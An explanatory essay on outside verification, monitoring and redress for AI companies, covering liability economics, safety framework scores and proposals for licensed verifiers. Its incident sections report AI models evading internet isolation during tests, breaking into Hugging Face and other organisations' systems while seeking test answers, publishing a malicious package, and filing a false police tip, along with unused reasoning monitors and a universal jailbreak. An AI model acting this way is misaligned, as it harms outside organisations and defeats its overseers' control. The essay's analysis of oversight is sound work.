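# Independent checks on AI companies: how outside verification, monitoring and user protection could work, who would pay, and who would check the checkers

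## What an outside check on an AI company is

An outside check on an AI company is an arrangement that lets people who do not work for the company verify its claims about its products, watch how the products behave after release, or get a remedy for someone the products have harmed. AI companies now do most of this work themselves. Other industries rely more on outsiders, such as accountants who examine company books, laboratories that test consumer goods, and inspectors who visit food plants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with those fields and concludes that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny.

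### Who is involved

A developer is a company that trains an AI model. A deployer makes a model available to other people, for instance as a chatbot or as a service that other firms can build on. Business customers, such as banks, hospitals and software firms, buy access to a model, and a customer that builds its own product on the model becomes a deployer too. Users are the people who type in questions.

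A system can also affect people who never use it. Ibison, in *AI and countervailing power in the UK*, describes how Britain's welfare department ran claims for advance benefit payments through a fraud-detection system that turned out to be biased. The claimants had not chosen the system and had no dealings with its developer.

The leading developers are usually deployers as well. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is expensive, and selling access to it is the obvious way to earn the money back. Keeping the model on the company's own servers also makes it harder to copy and easier to change. The same company therefore decides how much testing to do, reads the results, sets the launch date and collects the revenue.

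### What the company knows and what it earns

Outside checks address two problems. The first is that the company knows far more about its system than anyone else. It holds the training records, internal test results and incident reports, while outsiders have only the product and whatever the company publishes. Brundage and colleagues list what such publications tend to leave out: the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds more generally, and whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. Publishing more would help only up to a point, because some details should stay confidential (a full account of a safeguard's weak spots would help an attacker) and others mean little to readers without expertise.

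The other problem is that the company profits from deployment. A delay costs it sales, and the people best placed to find a reason for delay work for it. This matters even if nobody lies, because test results are often ambiguous and a manager with a launch date has a motive to prefer the reassuring reading.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, modeled how superior knowledge and weak incentives interact in any risky activity in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In his model, a firm spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society does best when the total x + p(x)h is smallest, which happens when one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

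A firm that worries only about lawsuits minimises a different sum, x + p(x) · q · min(h, y). Here x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of harm at that level of care, h is the size of the harm, q is the probability that victims sue, and y is the firm's assets, which limit what it can pay out. Suppose the possible harm is $10 billion, the firm has $2 billion in assets, and there is an even chance of a suit. The firm will then take only the care that would suit a harm of $1 billion, even though it knows the harm could be ten times larger.

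Regulation has the opposite weakness, because the regulator in Shavell's model can compel care but cannot see how dangerous each firm is. It therefore sets one standard based on the average, which leads safe firms to spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. Combining regulation with liability is often best, since the standard sets a minimum and the threat of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous firms above it. If lawsuits are unlikely enough, or firms' assets small enough, liability adds nothing to regulation. A companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), adds administrative costs to the comparison, and someone must pay these costs for outside checks too.

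The model contains no auditors, but their role in it would be fairly clear. An outsider who can measure the danger of a particular firm's system gives the regulator information it lacks. An outsider who keeps records of harm raises q, the chance of a suit, because two of the reasons Shavell gives for why people don't sue are that harm is hard to trace and is spread thinly over many people. Even with a higher q, the firm can't lose more in court than its assets. A regulator who knows the danger can avoid that limit by requiring the firm to take care, since such a rule works however little the firm could pay in damages.

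This theory is about accidents in general. It isn't based on data about AI and fits AI imperfectly. It leaves out reputation, although a company that harms its customers may lose them only if they find out. The basic model also assumes that each firm knows its own h, but AI developers often learn what a new AI model can do only by testing it, and sometimes only after release. Shavell extends the basic model to a case where the regulator knows something about the risk that the firms don't, and in that case a firm that underestimates the danger takes even less care. With a new AI model, nobody may know the risk yet. Outside testing would then be worth having even if every company were honest, because it can find risks that nobody knew about.

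### Countervailing power

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith introduced the term "countervailing power" for a well-known version of the idea that strong companies need strong counterparts. The chapter on it is reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (Galbraith 2001). Economists had expected competition to restrain powerful firms, since a seller that overcharges loses customers to its rivals. Galbraith thought that competition had largely stopped restraining firms in industries with a handful of giants, and that the firms' customers, suppliers and workers had come to restrain them instead.

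Steel was one of Galbraith's examples. In the early 1920s American steelworkers worked a seventy-two-hour week, with a twenty-four-hour stint every two weeks when the shifts changed. Galbraith argued that this treatment did more to produce the steelworkers' union than any organiser's talent. Another example was retail, where a big grocery chain could force a manufacturer's price down by threatening to make the product itself, or just by keeping the manufacturer guessing about the next order.

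He expected such counterforces to arise largely by themselves, because power on one side of a market gives the other side both a need to organise and a reward for doing so. A union or chain store that succeeds takes a share of the strong firm's profits. As a common rule, he wrote, "we can rely on countervailing power to appear". He allowed for exceptions when people are unable to organise and when demand exceeds supply, since a seller with a queue of buyers need not give way to any of them.

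Vance (1954), in *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power*, a hostile Marxist review, pointed out that coal mining and clothing had strong unions but weak employers, so the unions there were not a response to great power. Galbraith later conceded that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme". Later evidence is mixed. Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, a survey of the economics, cites studies of medicines and hospital services in which large buyers got discounts only where suppliers competed with one another. Snyder also reports that it is unclear whether discounts reach consumers, and that in some models a stronger middleman makes consumers worse off.

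Galbraith looked for restraint from the other side of the market rather than from competitors, and his approach carries over to AI. Rival developers are under the same pressure to launch, so it makes sense to look to customers, users, workers and the public. He also noted that car makers and oil companies had protected themselves from powerful retailers by controlling distribution all the way to the consumer, and a developer that runs its own chatbot has done much the same.

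The self-starting part doesn't apply well to AI safety. A chain store that negotiates a lower price keeps the savings or uses them to attract customers. A researcher who spends a year proving that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice gets no share of the benefit, which is spread thinly across a very large number of strangers. Price is also easy to see, whereas a buyer of AI services can't judge a model's safety as easily. Large business customers have some leverage, at least when they could switch suppliers, but Snyder's doubt about discounts also applies to safety, because a hospital group may negotiate protection for itself and none for its patients.

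The evidence on AI is thin, but it also suggests that a counterforce has not organised itself. Ibison's account comes from a November 2024 workshop at which the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, gathered experts from eight possible sources of countervailing power over AI. The participants said secrecy and lack of money held back all eight. Campaign groups were short of funds, non-disclosure agreements silenced whistleblowers, and academics depended on the companies for computing power and data. These findings are the opinions of invited participants, many of whom would like more funding, and were not based on measurements.

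In *John Kenneth Galbraith*, a review of the book, Meissner (1953) stressed that Galbraith had "no blind faith in the automaticity" of the process and made it a duty of government to help weak parties gain strength. One current proposal along these lines would have governments license or approve private checkers, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Meissner's main worry was that power blocs tend to take over the government that is supposed to balance them. Checkers face a similar risk, usually called capture, of coming to serve the companies they check, or some other interest, instead of the public.

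### Why an internal safety team is not a counterweight

An outside check on an AI company is a body or tool outside the company that can find out what the company is doing and limit or correct it. It needs both abilities. A newspaper can expose a fault, but it depends on its readers or a court to limit or correct what the company does.

A company's own safety team may be very good at finding problems. It has access that outsiders lack, and in some companies it can delay a launch, which most outside testers cannot do. But it works for the executives whose plans it examines, and they set its budget, decide what it may publish, and can overrule or dissolve it. A board committee is further from the daily pressure, but its job is to look after the company, and the public normally learns its conclusions only if the company releases them. Both bodies therefore have a conflict of interest when making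 a product safer would reduce the company's revenue.

Ibison's list of eight includes corporate governance and competition between companies. Both can restrain a company, but neither is countervailing power in Galbraith's sense, and he coined the term to distinguish it from competition. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. She can still be a counterweight if another organisation employs her and she is free to report what she finds. The harder cases are contractual. Under a company-pays model, the company chooses and pays its own checker, and a redaction right lets it remove information from the checker's published report. Such a checker is formally outside the company, but its independence in practice depends on the terms of the contract.

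### Verification, monitoring and user protection

Outside checks do three jobs. The first, verification, means checking whether a specific claim by a company is true. An inspector who runs petrol from a pump into a measuring can is verifying that a litre on the display is a litre. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gives an AI example, in which a user with sensitive documents to translate wants to know whether a translation system protects privacy as its maker promises. Evaluations and audits both contribute to verification. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is broader and involves a structured examination of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information that is not public.

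Monitoring is continuing observation of a system in use. A gauge in the river below a factory, for example, takes readings all week and detects a discharge on Sunday night that an inspector visiting on Tuesday would miss. The AI equivalent could be as simple as an outside group asking a chatbot the same few hundred questions every day and recording when the answers change. In their 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because the company changes the model or the software around it, or because people start to use it differently.

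User protection covers what happens to the people an AI system affects. When they are harmed, they need redress, which is a way to have a decision reversed, a fault fixed or a loss compensated. When a shop takes payment and never sends the goods, for example, the card-holder's bank can often return the money without the customer having to explain what the shop did wrong. Similarly, if a benefit claimant's payment stops because an AI system flagged the claim, the claimant needs someone with the authority to review the decision and restore the money. Despite its name, user protection has to include people like this claimant, who never used the system.

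A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. A translation service might keep all its privacy promises and still get the dose on a prescription wrong, and an auditor who checked only the promises would miss the error.

### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published in April 2020, is an early statement of this programme. It grew out of a workshop held a year earlier, and its several dozen authors included academics and staff of OpenAI and Google. AI companies had by then published many sets of ethical principles, but Brundage and colleagues objected that these were not binding and that outsiders had little way to tell whether a company followed them. Passengers, they wrote, trust aircraft makers because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around them, not because of publicity campaigns about safety. The report acknowledged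 that recent crashes had shown even these safeguards to be imperfect.

The report proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true people can assess with evidence and arguments. "We delete conversations after thirty days" is such a claim, but "We take privacy seriously" is not. The report made ten recommendations, on institutions, software and hardware. The first was to set up a task force on how to conduct and pay for third-party audits, as an alternative to companies assessing themselves. Others were to reward people who report flaws, share information about incidents, keep records that let an investigator trace how an accident happened, and give academics public money for the computing power to test industry's claims. The report acknowledged in a footnote that verification would not be enough by itself, since some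 important claims cannot be verified and public bodies would still have to bring developers' incentives into line with the public interest.

The 2026 paper has the same lead author, Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI in 2020 and has since moved to AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing. It recommends much more. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions, and would grade their confidence on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels. Some of the paper's other authors work at organisations that evaluate AI systems, including Apollo Research and METR, and such organisations would presumably get more work if auditing grew as the paper recommends.

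## Deciding whether a company's own safety work is enough

Auditing on the scale that Brundage and colleagues recommend would be expensive, and it makes sense only where companies' own safety work falls short. The leading developers do a lot of this work. They employ safety researchers, test models before release and publish policies on what they will do if a model proves dangerous. The worry is that the work may not survive once it becomes costly. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

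1. Safety work costs a company time and money.
2. Rivals give the company a reason to spend less of both.
3. Most of its safety commitments are voluntary, and the company that made them can rewrite them.
4. People outside the company often can't see when it has weakened a commitment or stopped keeping it.
5. Safety that depends on the company alone may therefore not last.

This conclusion is modest because it could be true even if every company were careful today. But it depends on all four premises. If safety work were free, a company would have no reason to skimp on it, and if outsiders could see every lapse, the company would have trouble getting away with one.

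### Cost, rivals and rewritten promises

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published that August, OpenAI says it paused part of the training of models it meant to release, moved staff to security and safety work, and was keeping its largest planned training run for such models on hold. It said this response brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Some safety work pays for itself, because customers prefer a chatbot that doesn't invent refund policies. The argument is about safety work that doesn't, such as guarding a research model that no customer will ever use.

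Pressure from rivals affects companies' own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. The version issued in April 2025 lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including a promise to announce any such change publicly, but its requirements still depend partly on what other developers do.

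Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a larger change in February 2026. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, it had promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. The new version weakened the policy by dropping the promise to pause alone. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. But the new version also strengthened the policy by committing the company to publish regular risk reports.

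Neither rewrite proves bad faith. Developers learn new things about their models every few months, and a policy that nobody could revise would soon be useless. OpenAI's pause in 2026 also shows that a company can slow down despite competition. But the pause followed a very public accident, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a fault that nobody else knew about.

Anyone can compare two versions of a published policy, and California now requires the largest developers to publish a justification when they make a material change. It is much harder for outsiders to see what a company does in practice. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against its use in developing frontier language models, and users could not see when those safeguards were operating. Anthropic apologised and made them visible after complaints (Fortune, 2026).

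Sometimes the company doesn't notice the lapse either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in bioweapon filtering on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had overlooked those platforms in its February risk report. After finding the gap, it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low" and warned of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It deserves some credit for correcting its report in public. But an outside tip had alerted it to another failure on the same platforms, and while the gap was open, readers of the February report couldn't have known that the rating left something out.

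### How twelve companies' policies scored

Researchers call policies like these frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, then scored each company on every criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

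A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best existing practices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Appointing a risk officer requires no scientific breakthrough, yet only Anthropic described such an executive role in any detail, scoring 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 got 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who are a weaker check than outside auditors.

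The frameworks' wording is also a problem. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final say. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards together without any company breaking its commitments.

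The scores are based on documents, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. They reflect whether a commitment exists more than how good it is, and the grading took judgement. All the authors did the work at SaferAI, and the benchmark came from an earlier paper by one of them, Siméon Campos. The percentages therefore measure how closely companies match one group's idea of good risk management. The finding about wording depends less on that benchmark, because if a company promises only that it "may consider" a pause, nobody can later show that it broke the promise.

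Laws that rely on the frameworks have the same weakness. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Because companies write their own frameworks, the threat of fines gives them a reason to make their commitments vaguer.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

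The accidents that companies disclosed in 2026 are better evidence than any policy document because they show who noticed when precautions failed. They all involved AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got around the controls, exchanged information with one another, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for answers to the test. OpenAI said that they obtained limited private data, and that a research model it did not plan to release was chiefly responsible.

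Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. Accounts differ on what OpenAI knew and when. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* gives OpenAI's first version, in which OpenAI's security team discovered unusual activity, Hugging Face's team stopped it on their side, and the two then got in touch. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report in which anonymous sources said OpenAI was unaware until Hugging Face's post. OpenAI's own August timeline partly reconciles the two accounts. A security alert did go off at OpenAI, but on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and staff connected it to the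 intrusion on July 20.

In late May, nearly eight weeks before that alert, a team inside OpenAI had already seen an agent communicating and using the internet in ways the company had not allowed. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant what the team had seen was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little generous, since OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident.

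An outside test before release would not have helped, because nobody was going to release the main model. An outsider entitled to ask which internal tests the monitors covered could have found the gap in an afternoon. An embedded evaluator might also have passed on the warning from May, but could have misjudged it as OpenAI's staff did.

Outside pressure did matter afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI would not say when it would provide them. A few days later, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26, the same day METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation.

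### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published by Anthropic on July 30, reports that in six of those runs Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The worst case exposed several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security system removed it after about an hour.

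The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone connected it with Claude. Anthropic moved fast once it began its review on July 23. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, found all three incidents the next day and notified the victims on July 27. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set of runs that its first scan had skipped, including a fourth incident, from January. It also reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Of these episodes, this is the clearest sign that an outside check helps. Anthropic had to assemble a complete file for METR, and doing so led it to the missed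 incident before METR had read those transcripts.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On October 9, Anthropic published a further set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms, and accessed data that should have required payment or a credential. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

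On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a Philadelphia Police Department page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, claiming to recall a person near the scene. Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had orders not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

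Anthropic discovered the tip in its own logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on October 7, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had been unaware of the tip, and when they checked, they found that it had gone to spam and never reached an investigator, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported. They called the delay "unacceptable".

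Nobody was harmed here, mostly by luck. A yearly audit would probably have missed the tip, since it was one form in a large volume of logs. Cheaper measures look more promising. Someone reading the test plan beforehand could have asked why a model was allowed to fill in forms on strangers' websites. Regular checks of the logs, by anyone, would have shortened the 72 days. A fixed deadline for telling victims would also have shortened the nine-day delay. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

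Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew about the July incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This seems right for Anthropic's cases, but it is only half right for OpenAI's. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, although the public did not yet know who the attacker was. Freedman and Hadfield also have a stake in this debate, because their article supports a bill in Congress to license independent verification organisations and Freedman runs Fathom, a group that campaigns for them.

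### Outside testers have accidents too

The same incidents are also evidence against outside checks. All four of the break-ins that Anthropic found happened in test environments built by an outside firm. At least the first three involved Irregular, which designs and helps to run cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company noticed. Anthropic says that both it and its partner could have checked the connections beforehand and read the records more thoroughly. Every outside partner adds a handover where each side can assume that the other has done the security checks.

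The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had a similar accident. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had already disclosed the incident in its own report, and it no longer enables internet access by default.

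Moving a dangerous test out of the company doesn't make it safe. The testers need the same containment as the developer, and somebody has to check that they have it. But these accidents give little support to relying on companies alone, because Irregular was working for Anthropic on its tests, and Anthropic's own monitoring missed the problem for months.

### The case for relying on companies

The best argument for leaving safety to the companies is that they know the most. Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days of starting to look. For its larger search it had Claude read 9.2 million transcripts, and few outsiders have the staff, the computing power or the model to do that. But expertise doesn't guarantee that a company will look, and Anthropic started looking after a rival had been embarrassed. Experts also judge their own work generously. METR later found that Anthropic's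 August risk report had understated how much its AI progress was speeding up. Some of the expertise is also already outside the companies, and Freedman and Hadfield point to METR, Apollo Research and the large audit firms.

Companies also have reputations to protect, which can make them respond quickly. In the Fable 5 episode, users complained, and Anthropic apologised and changed the product. But concern for reputation can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic read its own logs, found the Philadelphia tip and reported it, and then faced headlines about a fake murder tip. A company that never read its logs would have avoided those headlines. If every developer had to undergo the same outside check, the honest ones would lose less by looking for problems themselves.

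In Shavell's model, the threat of lawsuits is too weak when victims are unlikely to sue. In the July incidents, for example, two organisations didn't know that anyone had been in their systems, so they could hardly have sued until Anthropic told them.

Customers can also leave, but that protects the public only if the customers are the ones harmed. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. Its customers therefore had little direct reason to leave, and their freedom to do so did not protect Hugging Face, which was harmed. The Philadelphia police were in the same position with Anthropic.

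Speed is probably the companies' best argument for handling safety themselves. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it saw a problem. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. No regulator will act that quickly, and requiring an outside body to approve every change would slow everything down, including repairs. This is a good reason to leave the power to stop an activity with the company. It is a weaker reason to leave detection entirely to the company, because in these cases companies responded within hours or days to problems that had gone unrecognised for weeks or months.

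The last argument against outside access is the need for secrecy. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October cases, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Each extra person with access to a model or its records could also leak them. These are strong reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons not to let a few people look under strict terms. Anthropic accepted this when it agreed to share transcripts with METR that it would not release to the public.

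Together, these arguments make a good case for keeping the company as the first line of defence. But they all fail in roughly the same situation, when a fault hurts people who are not the company's customers and only the company can find out about it.

### When an outside check is worth its cost

Most AI products don't need an outside check. Whether a particular one does depends on how bad a failure could be, whether anyone could undo it, whether the people affected would notice it themselves, and whether another body with real powers already watches for it.

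The first two questions determine how much is at stake, and the other two determine how much a new check would add. The value of the check is roughly the product of the two, so a very dangerous system that a competent regulator already inspects may gain little from another inspector. Suppose that a fault would do $50 million of permanent harm, that there is a 2% chance each year that such a fault arises and the company misses it, and that an outside check would catch half of these faults in time. The check is then worth up to $500,000 a year. If users would spot the fault on the first day and the company could reverse nearly all the harm, the same check might be worth $5,000. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be rough guesses, but even a rough guess will often show clearly whether a system needs an outside check.

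| System | Severity | Can anyone undo the harm? | Would those affected notice? | Existing oversight | Sensible outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing assistant | Low | Yes | Usually at once | Consumer law | None |
| Tool that flags benefit claims as suspicious | High for the claimant | Partly, if someone reviews the claim soon | They notice the lost payment, rarely the cause | Courts and appeals, often slow | Tests for bias, and a reviewer who can restore payments |
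| Agent tested on live websites | Usually low | Usually | Often not | Little | Review of the test plan, and a deadline for notifying victims |
| Frontier model tested for hacking ability | Very high | Often not, since nobody can recall stolen data | Sometimes, and late | Mostly voluntary | Continuing access for outsiders, including to internal tests |

The downsides of outside checks should include staff time, delay, the risk of leaks and the accidents that checkers cause. Given AISI's nine runs out of 43, the accident risk can't be zero for tests of hacking ability. It may be close to zero for checkers who only read records, which is a reason to try that kind of check first.

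Existing oversight should count only if it is working. Under a voluntary White House accord, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but those auditors can't find problems until the companies hire them.

Severity is the hardest of the four to judge for a new frontier model. OpenAI, for example, began its July tests partly to find out what safeguards its models would need. When the severity is unknown, a short outside review of how the company contains and monitors its tests costs little and can show whether a full audit would be worth the money.

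## Choosing who does the checking and what power they have

An outside checker needs the skill to find a fault and the power to get it fixed, and few organisations have both. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any forbidden subject. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI was unable to test the final version properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI released the model anyway, since nothing required it to wait.

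### The candidates

The bodies that could do the checking differ in expertise, independence from the company, legal power and speed. Only a government regulator can compel a company to act. It can demand documents, impose fines or ban a product, and it doesn't need the company's money or permission, although politicians may pressure it. Its usual weaknesses are expertise and speed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that ordinary regulation would adapt too slowly to AI. California's experience so far gives this some support, since the state has allowed one of its agencies almost sixteen months just to write the criteria for approving private checkers.

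A government can also set up a testing institute, such as AISI or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's work on GPT-5.5 suggests that a public body can recruit very good testers. But companies give these institutes access voluntarily, so the institutes are as independent as a regulator but lack a regulator's powers.

A licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) could pay its staff more than the civil service does and specialise in one kind of risk. Its power would depend entirely on the licensing law, which might require companies to hire an IVO, reward them for doing so, or do neither. The first American licensing schemes have not started, so nobody knows how well IVOs would perform.

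Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have some of the best expertise and can start work as soon as a company agrees, but they have no legal power and the company can stop inviting them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with the developers' own staff. The two groups often move in the same circles and think alike about which risks matter, so an evaluator who takes no money from a company could still overlook the same things as the company. Kalkar and her co-authors work for evaluation organisations and would gain from a broader market, but this criticism also applies to their own profession.

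The last candidate is a commercial audit firm. Much of what an outsider would check at an AI company is ordinary audit work, such as whether a required test took place and who approved the launch. Large firms have plenty of people who can do this. Fewer of their staff can attack a model's safeguards, but firms can hire specialists. The bigger doubt is whether these firms would be independent, because they also want to keep their clients. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, argues that an auditor's reputation keeps it honest. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But Andersen approved those accounts despite having so much to lose, so the example supports the opposite view at least as well.

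Insurers could also become checkers, because they pay when a company they have covered causes harm.

### Hadfield's regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, wants to combine a government's power with private expertise. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which inspired much of Ball's proposal. A government sets the outcomes that private regulators must achieve, and licenses several of them in the same field. Each company must choose one regulator but can switch to another, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. This gives them a reason to invent better checking methods, including ones that use AI.

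Suppose a government decided that no more than one in 10,000 attempts to get bioweapons advice from a model should succeed. One private regulator might employ people to attack its clients' models, and another might build an AI system that attacks them continuously. The government would need to measure the success rate and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients kept missing the target, but it wouldn't need to know much about either method.

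Judging regulators by outcomes works best for harms that are common enough to count. For catastrophes, a clean record is weak evidence of good oversight. If strict oversight leaves a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and lax oversight leaves a 2% chance, the strict regulator has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and the lax regulator has an 82% chance. A government that looked only at outcomes could hardly tell them apart. It would have to rely on test results instead, and would need enough expertise to judge whether the tests were good.

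In the 2023 version, every company had to have a regulator but could choose which one. More recent versions are usually voluntary. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets safety standards, licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to earn "a trusted signal" and more certainty about their legal position. Hadfield described the model in similar terms in a Fathom press release when Connecticut adopted a pilot. This is a big change, because a careless company can choose not to be checked at all under a voluntary scheme.

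### Ball's private governance proposal

Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper, gives companies a stronger reason to volunteer. They accept private oversight and in return get protection from some lawsuits. The scheme would work like this:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private bodies with technical skill and independence from the industry.
2. A developer that wants to join chooses one of these bodies, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
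3. As long as the developer stays certified, people can't sue it in tort over harm that someone else causes by misusing its models. (A tort is a wrongful act, such as negligence, for which the victim can claim damages.)
4. The developer loses this protection if the private body withdraws its certificate, or if it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission regularly reviews the private bodies. If it revokes the licence of a negligent one, all of that body's clients lose their protection.

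The protection is limited. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but not the developer. But if the developer's own model escaped from a test and attacked another company, that company could still sue the developer. Ball gives almost exactly this example, so OpenAI would have had no protection from lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

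Ball argues that AI is a platform technology, like the telephone network or the electricity supply. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone. Without protection from lawsuits, he thinks, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first safety standards, and one bad ruling could set the American industry back. He also notes that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims. But the telephone comparison is weakened by the fact that AI developers are in a much better position than phone companies to prevent misuse. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor how people use them, whereas phone companies don't listen to their customers' calls.

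Shavell's model helps show which companies would accept the trade. Protection from lawsuits saves a company the damages it would otherwise expect to pay. In the earlier example, the harm is $10 billion, the company has $2 billion in assets, and there is an even chance of a suit. If the harm has a 1% chance of happening each year, protection is worth $10 million a year to the company, while the expected harm to the public is $100 million a year. If certification costs the company $15 million in fees, staff time and delays, it will stay out, even if certification would prevent most of that harm. The offer is therefore least attractive to companies that have few assets or whose victims rarely sue, which are also the companies that lawsuits restrain least.

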